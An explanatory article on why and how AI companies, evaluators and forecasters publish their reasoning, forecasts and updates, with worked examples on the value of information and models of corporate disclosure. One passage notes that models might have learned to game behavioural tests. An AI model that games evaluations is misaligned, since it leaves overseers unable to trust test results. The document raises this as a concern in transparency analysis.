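# Public disclosure of reasoning, bets and updates by AI organisations

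## What does it mean for an AI organisation to publish its reasoning, bets and updates?

Organisations that build, test, study or fund artificial intelligence (AI) hold beliefs about how fast the technology is advancing, what it will be able to do and how best to handle it. Many of those beliefs rest on evidence that outsiders have never seen, such as tests of unreleased AI models. Disclosure means sharing such information outside the organisation, either with everyone or with a restricted group. It can cover the beliefs, the evidence for them, the plans that depend on them and any later change of mind.

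Since at least 2022, researchers have asked AI companies to publish their plans for keeping AI systems safe. The matter became more pressing in 2026. In September, Ajeya Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders now wanted to slow AI development more broadly. To judge whether a broader slowdown is wise, outsiders need to know what the companies believe and why.

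### The organisations and what they measure

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest current capability. Evaluators test those models and examine the companies' practices from outside. One evaluator, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also provide some of the model access it uses for research. Research nonprofits such as the AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publish forecasts but don't train large models. Funders decide which of this work gets money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed over $5 billion in grants since 2014 to causes including AI safety.

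Much of what the companies know concerns internal models, which they use but have not released to the public. An internal model can already be writing a company's code while outsiders still judge the state of AI by an older model.

Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model: the model reads a great deal of text and learns to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To compute the loss, researchers take text that they kept out of the training data, note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

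loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 of its models, all measured on one fixed set of the company's own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.11. Companies usually keep these numbers to themselves, and the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka called OpenAI's disclosure "great and rare transparency" (2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

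AI research acceleration is how much AI systems speed up the development of further AI systems. If a company does in one month what would have taken it two months without AI, the acceleration is twofold. Nobody can observe how long the work would have taken without AI, so every such figure is an estimate. The estimate has to exclude any speedup from hiring more people or buying more computers. Measuring how much faster engineers write code is not enough, because research also involves choosing experiments and waiting for their results.

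### Reasoning, bets, forecasts and updates

Reasoning is the evidence, assumptions and inferences that lead an organisation to a belief or decision, stated so that others can check them. A benchmark score, a model's mark on a fixed set of test problems, is at most one piece of evidence, and someone still has to explain what follows from it. Cotra points out that companies report scores on tests of whether models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that OpenAI published its tests of whether its model o1-preview could help people make biological weapons, but an independent analyst still could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk.

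System cards are closer to reasoning, since a company uses them to describe a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards, but they are about the model. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic promises to be open in its system cards about where Claude's behaviour departs from those intentions. A reader could know all of that without knowing what Anthropic expects its models to do in two years' time. For this reason, Transformer asked companies for projections of risk over the coming months and years as well as test results.

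A strategic bet is a course of action that requires significant sacrifice and succeeds only if some uncertain beliefs are true. Anthropic has published one. Business Today (2026) reported that the company believes powerful AI is coming whether or not any single company builds it, and concludes that safety-focused developers should stay at the frontier rather than leave it to less cautious rivals. An outsider can name ways this bet could fail. For instance, Anthropic's presence might push its rivals to go faster, or commercial pressure might make Anthropic no more careful than they are. By contrast, an organisation can adopt a slogan such as "AI for the benefit of everyone" without sacrificing anything, and no event could show that the slogan was a mistake.

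A forecast is a statement about a future event, ideally with a date, a probability and a test for whether it came true. People confuse forecasts with commitments because both concern the future and companies often announce them together. A company that fails to keep a commitment has broken its word, whereas one whose forecast fails was wrong or unlucky. Transformer reports that Google had committed to publishing reports for all significant new public models, then released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results. Plans fall between forecasts and commitments. AI Lab Watch, independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's project to assess companies' safety efforts, recommends that companies explain what they would do in various situations and keep those explanations separate from binding commitments. Otherwise, companies may not disclose their plans for fear of being held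 to them. The project also favours conditional commitments, in which a company promises a safety measure if a given warning sign appears or if all its rivals promise it too.

An update is a change in an organisation's belief or plan, together with the information that caused it. A company that replaces one safety policy with another without explaining why has not published an update in this sense, because readers must guess what it learned.

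### One belief, stated four ways

Suppose that the leaders of an imaginary AI company believe that AI will soon do most of the company's research. They could simply announce it:

> AI will do most of our research by 2028.

A reader can do little with this claim except believe it or not. It is unclear whether "by 2028" means the start of the year or the end, and whether "most" refers to hours of work, the number of experiments or the value of the results. If people are still running the experiments in 2029, the company can pick whichever meaning suits it.

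The leaders could give their reasoning:

> We expect AI to do most of our research by 2028, mainly because the length of programming task our best internal model can finish has doubled about every five months for two years. We also assume that a model good at programming will become good at choosing experiments. Our only evidence for this is the impressions of twelve senior staff.

A reader can now disagree with part of the argument. An outside researcher can check whether released models show a similar trend. Someone else may accept the trend but doubt the step from programming to choosing experiments, which the company admits is weakly supported. METR did this with a real argument in May 2026, when it responded to a risk report, Anthropic's periodic written judgement of the dangers its models pose. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.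 Part of that section relied on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Readers could not have tested the argument if Anthropic had published only the conclusion.

The leaders could also turn the belief into a forecast:

> Each month we will draw 200 finished research tasks at random, and a panel of outside researchers will judge who did the work. We are forecasting whether the panel will find, three months running, that AI did more than half of the tasks without a person correcting the result. We put a 25% chance on this happening by 31 December 2027, and a 60% chance by 31 December 2028.

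People can plan with a forecast like this. Suppose a public agency could spend £10 million on retraining research staff to avoid losing £25 million if the forecast comes true. The spending makes sense if the chance is above 40% (10/25), so an agency that trusts the company's numbers can hold off preparing for 2027 but should be ready by the end of 2028.

Readers can also score the forecast afterwards. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The company's 60% would score 0.16 if the event happened and 0.36 if it did not, while a forecaster who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25 either way. A single result proves little, since events with a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten, but a run of forecasts gives a track record. In *Grading AI 2027's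 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could compare their scenario with events because they had deliberately included many concrete, falsifiable predictions. A forecast is most useful when published with its reasoning, because a probability alone gives readers no argument to dispute.

Six months later, the leaders might publish an update:

> In March we gave this a 60% chance by the end of 2028. We now give it 40%. Over the summer, half of our project teams worked without our newest internal model. The teams that had it wrote code much faster but finished their projects no sooner, because their experiments had to wait for computing time.

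A reader now knows how strongly the company weighs a particular piece of evidence, and can apply that weight to a different starting view. The company lowered its odds from 3:2 to 2:3, dividing them by 2.25. Someone who had put the chance at 80% (odds of 4:1) and who accepts the company's weighing should come down to 64%. A reader who already knew that computing time was scarce should move less, because they had already counted some of this evidence. Neither reader could work out how far to move if the company had changed 60% to 40% without giving a reason.

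Real updates are messier than the invented example. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They gave four reasons for the change. METR had revised its measure of the length of task that AI can complete, and results had come in for three new models. The forecasters had also shortened their estimate of how long that task length takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last reason is a matter of judgement, and a reader whom the model did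 not impress can leave it out. The milestone is also harder to work with than the panel in the invented example, because companies are unlikely ever to face that exact choice and someone will have to decide when the milestone has been reached.

An update may report only a small change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier but that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Without that post, readers could not have known whether the forecasters had considered the new evidence or had stopped following it.

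### The reasoning transparency standard

Luke Muehlhauser (2017) wrote a guide for Open Philanthropy explaining what the funder meant by "reasoning transparency". It covers most of what makes the longer statements useful. The guide starts from a question that readers bring to any analysis: "How should I update my view in response to this?" Its three main recommendations are that authors open with a summary linking each main conclusion to the fuller argument for it, indicate which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

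Words such as "plausible" or "very likely" are enough for minor claims. For claims that a decision depends on, Muehlhauser suggests giving probabilities or ranges where they are worth the effort, because readers interpret "plausible" differently. One of his examples is Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI risk, which put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at no less than 10% "with moderate robustness" and no less than 1% "with high robustness". Readers could see from the two numbers how high the estimate was and how far it might fall if Open Philanthropy had misjudged something.

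When authors cite support for a claim, Muehlhauser wants them to say whether they examined a study carefully or skimmed it, and whether they can assess an expert's opinion or have to take it on trust. He praises the phrase "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which would rarely appear in a scientific paper. He also thinks authors should admit what they believed before they began. In his own report on consciousness, he warned readers not to treat its four main assumptions as results of his investigation, because he had held them from the start.

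Muehlhauser's most relevant advice for companies with secrets is that authors should say when they have reasoning they cannot share. One of his examples is an author who explains that his view rests on many undocumented conversations, and separates the parts of the argument that readers can check from the parts that depend on information he has not been able to share in full. An AI company could do the same with a forecast that relies on confidential measurements. Readers could not check the measurements, but they would know how much the forecast depended on them.

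The guide covers only how to write an analysis, so an organisation can follow every recommendation in the documents it publishes and still leave its most important beliefs unwritten. Following the guide in full also takes a lot of work. Muehlhauser describes a charity review with 125 endnotes by GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and says that this level of detail is probably not worth the effort for most analysts. Open Philanthropy wanted to share its findings so that others could learn from them, but it rejected the goal of explaining nearly everything so that outsiders could understand and critique the reasoning behind every decision. It thought that goal was right for GiveWell, whose main purpose is to advise the public.

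### Who receives the information

When a company publishes information, its rivals can read it too. When OpenAI released its loss figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgency of agreeing shared safety measures outweighed this. Cotra goes further and counts rivals among the audiences that most need the information, because companies cannot easily share details in private, for social and legal reasons. Their researchers therefore learn how others train and monitor models mainly from published papers, system cards and risk reports. She adds that scientists outside the companies have different incentives, since they would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but stand to gain far less from speed.

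Governments need some facts sooner, or in more detail, than the public does. Transformer gives the example of a company that learns its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon. Officials and biosecurity experts should hear of it immediately, but publishing the routes would spread the danger. Evaluators can inform governments too. METR's president, Chris Painter, argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems. METR published his written testimony in full, so senators and the public could read the same text.

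A company can let a vetted evaluator see material it will not publish and report conclusions from it. In autumn 2026, METR carried out what it calls a high-access assessment of AI research acceleration at Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company shared a private version of its August risk report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR wrote, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it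 aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

METR published that assessment on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected fully automated AI research in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They attributed the change to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising) and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Readers can trace the new forecast to METR's estimate, but they cannot check most of the evidence that METR considered most important.

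The AI Futures Project has proposed making AI research fully open to the public, as part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this would work. To a first approximation, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs, and run any experiment an AI researcher can run. Governments that disliked what they saw could then negotiate a ban on it.

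## How does withholding information affect other people's plans?

People outside an AI company have to make plans whether or not they know what the company knows. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better someone's choices would turn out, on average, if they had it before choosing. Information that wouldn't change any choice has no value in this sense.

### A worked example

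Imagine a funder of safety research who thinks very capable AI is equally likely to be two years away or eight. The funder has money for one programme. A fast programme would hire experienced people to fix problems in today's models. A slow one would train new researchers and pay for basic science, which achieves more in the end but nothing within two years. In arbitrary units of benefit, the payoffs are:

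| | AI arrives in 2 years | AI arrives in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fast programme | 10 | 4 |
| Slow programme | 0 | 12 |

With no further information, the fast programme is worth 7 on average (half of 10 plus half of 4) and the slow one is worth 6, so the funder picks the fast programme.

Now suppose a company knows the answer and truthfully discloses it before the funder chooses. Half the time the funder hears "short", runs the fast programme and gets 10. The other half, the funder hears "long", runs the slow programme and gets 12. The average is 11, so the disclosure is worth 4. The whole gain comes from the cases where AI is eight years away, because without the disclosure the funder would have run the fast programme in every case.

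Companies are rarely certain, so suppose instead that their message is right 80% of the time. After hearing "short", the funder expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 from the fast programme. After hearing "long", it expects 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 from the slow one. The average is 9.2, so the message still provides more than half the benefit of a perfect one. If the message is right with probability q, the funder expects 2 + 9q on average, provided q is above 5/9 (about 56%). Below that, the funder should run the fast programme whatever the company says, so the message has no value.

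A company that always says "short" doesn't help the funder either, because it would say so whatever the truth, and the funder would again average 7. A company raising money might behave roughly like this, since it gains from sounding close to a breakthrough. Trusting the wrong company can also be worse than hearing nothing. A funder who believed a company that always said "long" would run the slow programme every time and average 6.

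### Whose plans depend on it

A student who starts a doctorate in AI safety in 2026 may not finish until 2030 or later, which is a poor plan if AI will be doing most research by 2028. Funders must decide whether to spend their money now or keep some for later. Legislators must decide which models a law should cover and how soon it should take effect. Workers must decide whether to retrain, which depends on whether the new occupation will last long enough to repay the cost.

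People who defend against biological and cyber attacks need to know which threats will come first. In 2025, Transformer reported that Google had warned its Gemini models could reach a critical level of hacking ability within months. Someone maintaining widely used software might respond by postponing new features to repair old code.

Rival companies have to decide whether to slow down. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A rival considering whether to do the same would want to know how good Anthropic's internal models already were, because a six-week delay does less harm to a company that is well ahead.

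### What silence costs

Most obviously, withholding information delays other people's preparation. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose capabilities closer to the time they notice them. If a defence takes a year to build and a company notices the danger nine months before it releases a model, telling the defenders immediately leaves the public exposed for three months after the release, rather than the twelve months that would follow if the company waited until release day.

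When AI organisations withhold information, outsiders are also more likely to be wrong at the same time, because they all depend on the same public data. If nine funders each had an independent source that was right 80% of the time, a majority would be wrong at once only about 2% of the time. If all nine used the same source, they would all be wrong together 20% of the time, and in those cases nobody would have funded the other programme as a hedge.

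There is some evidence that most groups underestimated recent AI progress. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were the least accurate. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred, as did Benjamin Todd himself. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Their forecasts may have been closer because they had seen internal results, or because they always predict fast progress and progress happened to be fast in this period.

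Outsiders waste effort reconstructing what a company has worked out but not published. Lifland and colleagues used five simple models and an adapted version of their main one to forecast when AI would take over AI research. Anthropic has its own forecasts, and METR's staff saw the company's predictions of a future model's measurements, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Independent estimates can be a useful check on a company's own, but only if the company publishes its estimates.

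When AI organisations withhold information, other people have to guess at it, and even guesses that may well be right are a poor basis for a budget or a law. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, speculated that Anthropic might have its own model of AI timelines that differed substantially from the public ones. A commenter asked whether this meant that the model's conclusions were more conservative or less. After OpenAI published its loss figures, the commentator Nathan Calvin said he strongly suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contained the equivalent numbers, but added that he had no private information (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

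People inside the companies can plan with better information and better tools than outsiders. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reported that Anthropic staff informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. In early November, Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Employees who had watched the figures approach that threshold could already have considered them when deciding where to work or how much to save.

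### How far the public is behind

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave outsiders an unusually clear view of the gap between internal and public models. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published charts that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. Anthropic had scored them on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

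机器之心 reported that the August model scored 175.8, barely above the 174.6 of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out that month. Claude Opus 5.5 overtook the August model in September with 177.4, but the internal model from September scored 181.8. By early December, Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, was still below that at 179.4. The November internal model reached 186.3, and Kaplan confirmed that it was the strongest model in use inside the company. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November that predicted text better than its newest public one.

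The public was therefore about a month behind in one case and more than two months behind in the next. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, as Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated in April, a model two months ahead can handle tasks more than a third longer. Even if a company told the public about each internal model as soon as it existed, defenders would get only a few months' warning, so anyone whose preparations take a year also needs the company's forecasts.

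Counting internal models also changes the apparent trend. Between August and November, Anthropic's best public score rose by 4.8 points, while its internal models' score rose by 10.5. Three internal models are too few to establish a rate, but someone watching only public releases would have seen less than half of the internal rise.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic included internal models as well as public ones. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that a reader looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. He argues that this is no longer possible with the internal models on the graph. However, the newer internal models raised the estimated rate of progress only slightly, from about 1.7 times the old rate in an earlier system card to about 1.9 times.

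The choice of method matters more. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how its researchers analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. So internal models strengthen the case that progress has sped up, but they can't show by how much.

A published figure can leave readers with the wrong impression. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading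 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3. METR later concluded that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A legal threshold and a secret number

Legislators need this kind of information too. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act attach safety duties to frontier models, which both laws define using a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so the public has had to rely on outside estimates to judge which models exceed the threshold.

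On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that had pushed the frontier of AI capability, and that some used considerably less. IT之家 reported his statement in Chinese in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

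One outside estimate shows how large the error could be. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to that post, had guessed that initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. If those models are among the ones McCandlish meant, the guess was at least three times too high. Nesov then revisited his assumptions about Anthropic's number format, chip efficiency and amount of training text for a model of that size. He now thinks the company may have used the equivalent of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips rather than 50,000.

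McCandlish didn't name the models or give exact figures. Nesov points out that "most" would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold, and he thinks those two and Opus 5.5 probably are above it. If so, the laws cover the company's strongest models but miss some of the next best. This matters less where a law's duties apply to the whole company, since one training run above the threshold is enough to trigger them, but where the duties apply to each model separately, a model below the threshold can be exempt from them however capable it is.

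The threshold will probably miss more over time. Kaplan explained that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. He thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs in a single training run, even if it didn't try to slow down. It would still need a lot of compute for experiments and for generating training data, which a threshold for single runs doesn't cover. McCandlish said relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

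When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently, although it can't see its rivals' figures. For nearly six months, people considering this recommendation didn't know that most of the year's Claude models were under the existing limit. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, they would offset the tenfold reduction in just over two years. IT之家 reported that McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of training runs.

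Proposed international agreements rely on similar estimates. The AI Futures Project's plan for regulating AI jointly with China would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that governments could monitor every computing cluster big enough to use them dangerously. backslashN worried that this assumption might already be failing, and another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier to run, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed, reasoning that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOPs. This is also an outside estimate, and Anthropic could publish the actual figures.

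### How forecasters changed their minds

METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to revise their views within a week. The AI Futures Project published the most detailed revision. Its forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only even odds of happening before 2029.

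The forecasters also raised their estimates for AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's August estimate was a 23% chance by the end of 2027. In November, the group's estimates ranged from 35% to 65%.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings implied AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Their methods for projecting what would follow gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

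Cotra, who works at METR, called its report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She had not worked on the report or seen the unredacted version, so she had to reason from its public conclusions. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so if better algorithms alone have doubled the overall pace of progress, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If both matter about equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because improvements become harder to find, and noted that it was close to the twelvefold estimate from Anthropic's staff. She did not give a new date, but wrote that a naive extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year.

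In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, wrote that he had become much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research. He changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating. Research had already roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute for experiments, so he rejected the strongest version of the argument that compute would hold it back. He still thought compute could become a limit later.

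Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecasts and was surprised that others needed to make large ones. Company leaders had been warning for months that their private information pointed to fast progress. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, whereas the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Readers could also have used the figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on how much of the company's research AI was doing. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on this and found that AI would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

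Public results had already surprised some forecasters earlier in the year. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 the best models would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. The best models at the time could manage tasks of about five hours. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66. The model came out two and a half months after the previous record-holder, but at the long-run rate that increase would have taken more than seven months.

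Mowshowitz is right that the public evidence pointed towards faster progress. But the forecasters who revised their forecasts most follow AI for a living and had read that evidence, so it evidently had not convinced them. One likely reason is that they discounted what the companies said. Like the sender who always says "short", a company leader might announce rapid progress whether or not it was happening. METR had no product to sell, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its staff were much less likely to report a doubling that had not happened.

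## Why do organisations not disclose of their own accord?

If outsiders discount a company's claims, a company with good evidence gains by showing it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that this incentive could lead companies to disclose nearly everything, including bad news, a result economists call unravelling. AI companies do withhold information, so at least one of the assumptions behind the result must fail for them.

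### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes someone selling a box that contains between 0 and 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but can say nothing or something vague, such as "at least six". A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

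The same reasoning applies to ten AI companies, numbered from 1 to 10 by how good their news is. Investors know that each number belongs to one company, but not which one. They value each silent company at the average of all the silent ones, and a company discloses whenever doing so would raise its value.

| Round | Companies still silent | Value of a silent company | Companies that now disclose |
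|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | none |

Each time the better companies in the silent group disclose, the group's average falls, which gives the next-best companies a reason to disclose too. Company 1 never discloses, but by the end everyone can infer from its silence that it is the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman and a buyer. The buyer assumes that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

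The argument assumes that disclosure is free and that readers can check what a company tells them. Readers must also know that the company has news, and be suspicious when it doesn't share it. Finally, everyone whose opinion matters to the company must agree on which news is good.

The unravelling argument also assumes that the company gains when outsiders think better of it. Funders such as Coefficient Giving sell nothing and have no share price, so they lose little if people suspect the worst about their unpublished reasoning, and unravelling is unlikely to make them disclose it.

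### Trade secrets and other costs

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the model. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, teaches a simple version of it to students at Stanford. Suppose that a company's news is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and that disclosing it costs c. A company with news worth T keeps T − c if it discloses. If it stays silent along with every company below it, investors value it at their average, T/2. The company at the cut-off does equally well either way, so:

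T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c

If disclosure costs 1, companies below 2 stay silent, and if it costs 3, companies below 6 do. At a cost of 5 or more, nobody discloses, because even a company with perfect news would be left with at most 5, which it could get by staying silent. Silence also becomes harder to interpret, because the worst company is no longer the only one that stays silent.

The reason AI companies give most readily for not disclosing is that they would lose trade secrets. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to METR's report, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its loss figures would help competitors. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines information as proprietary if disclosing it lowers the present value of the firm's cash flows. By this definition, an AI company's view of which research directions will work is proprietary even if it contains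 no code or data.

Companies in other industries behave as the model predicts. Smith cites research finding that American companies often redact the contracts they have to file with the securities regulator. Managers also sometimes refuse to answer analysts' questions about amounts, locations or dates. In both cases the managers clearly have the information, so they are most likely withholding it because disclosure would harm them in some way.

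How much disclosure harms a company depends on what rivals would do with the news. Smith distinguishes news that discourages competitors, such as a firm's technical lead, from news that encourages them, such as strong demand for a product they all sell. Companies have good reason to publish the first kind and hide the second. A high benchmark score mostly advertises the company that achieved it, although it can also show rivals that something is possible. An explanation of how the company got the score, and why it expects the same methods to keep working, shows rivals where to invest. Competition therefore encourages companies to publish results but withhold the reasoning behind them.

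Legal risk also discourages disclosure. If a company writes that its next model has a 10% chance of helping someone carry out a serious attack, and an attack follows, the victims' lawyers can quote the estimate. A company that never wrote down a number is harder to sue for ignoring it. Published plans carry a similar risk if readers treat them as commitments.

However, the law can also push companies to disclose. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, possibly because they fear that investors will sue them for withholding it. They may also want a reputation for being forthcoming. Fear of investor lawsuits should matter more to AI companies once they sell shares to the public.

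Companies as a group would prefer that none of them disclosed. In the example with a cost of 1, four in five companies disclose, and companies end up with an average of 4.2 each. If they could all commit to silence, they would average 5. Disclosure changes how investors rank the companies but doesn't raise their average value, so the group gains nothing to offset the cost.

But companies' profits are only part of what matters. The imaginary funder of safety research gained 4 from a truthful message, but the company that sent it would receive none of that gain. Because the company would compare the cost of disclosure only with its own gain, it would often stay silent even when disclosure was worth far more to other people than it cost.

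### When outsiders don't know whether there is any news

In 1985 Ronald Dye found that managers may stay silent even when disclosure is free, if they sometimes have no news and cannot prove that they have none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and withholds a bad one, and buyers can't tell whether silence means the result was bad or inconclusive.

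Suppose again that news is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, but that each company has only a 50% chance of having any. Companies without news are worth 5 on average. If companies with news below T also stay silent, investors have to average the two groups, weighted by their size. At the cut-off, a company's news is worth exactly what investors would pay for a silent company:

T = (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × T/10 × T/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × T/10)

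This gives a cut-off of about 4.1. Roughly 29% of the silent companies are hiding bad news, and investors value them as highly as the companies that have no news to disclose.

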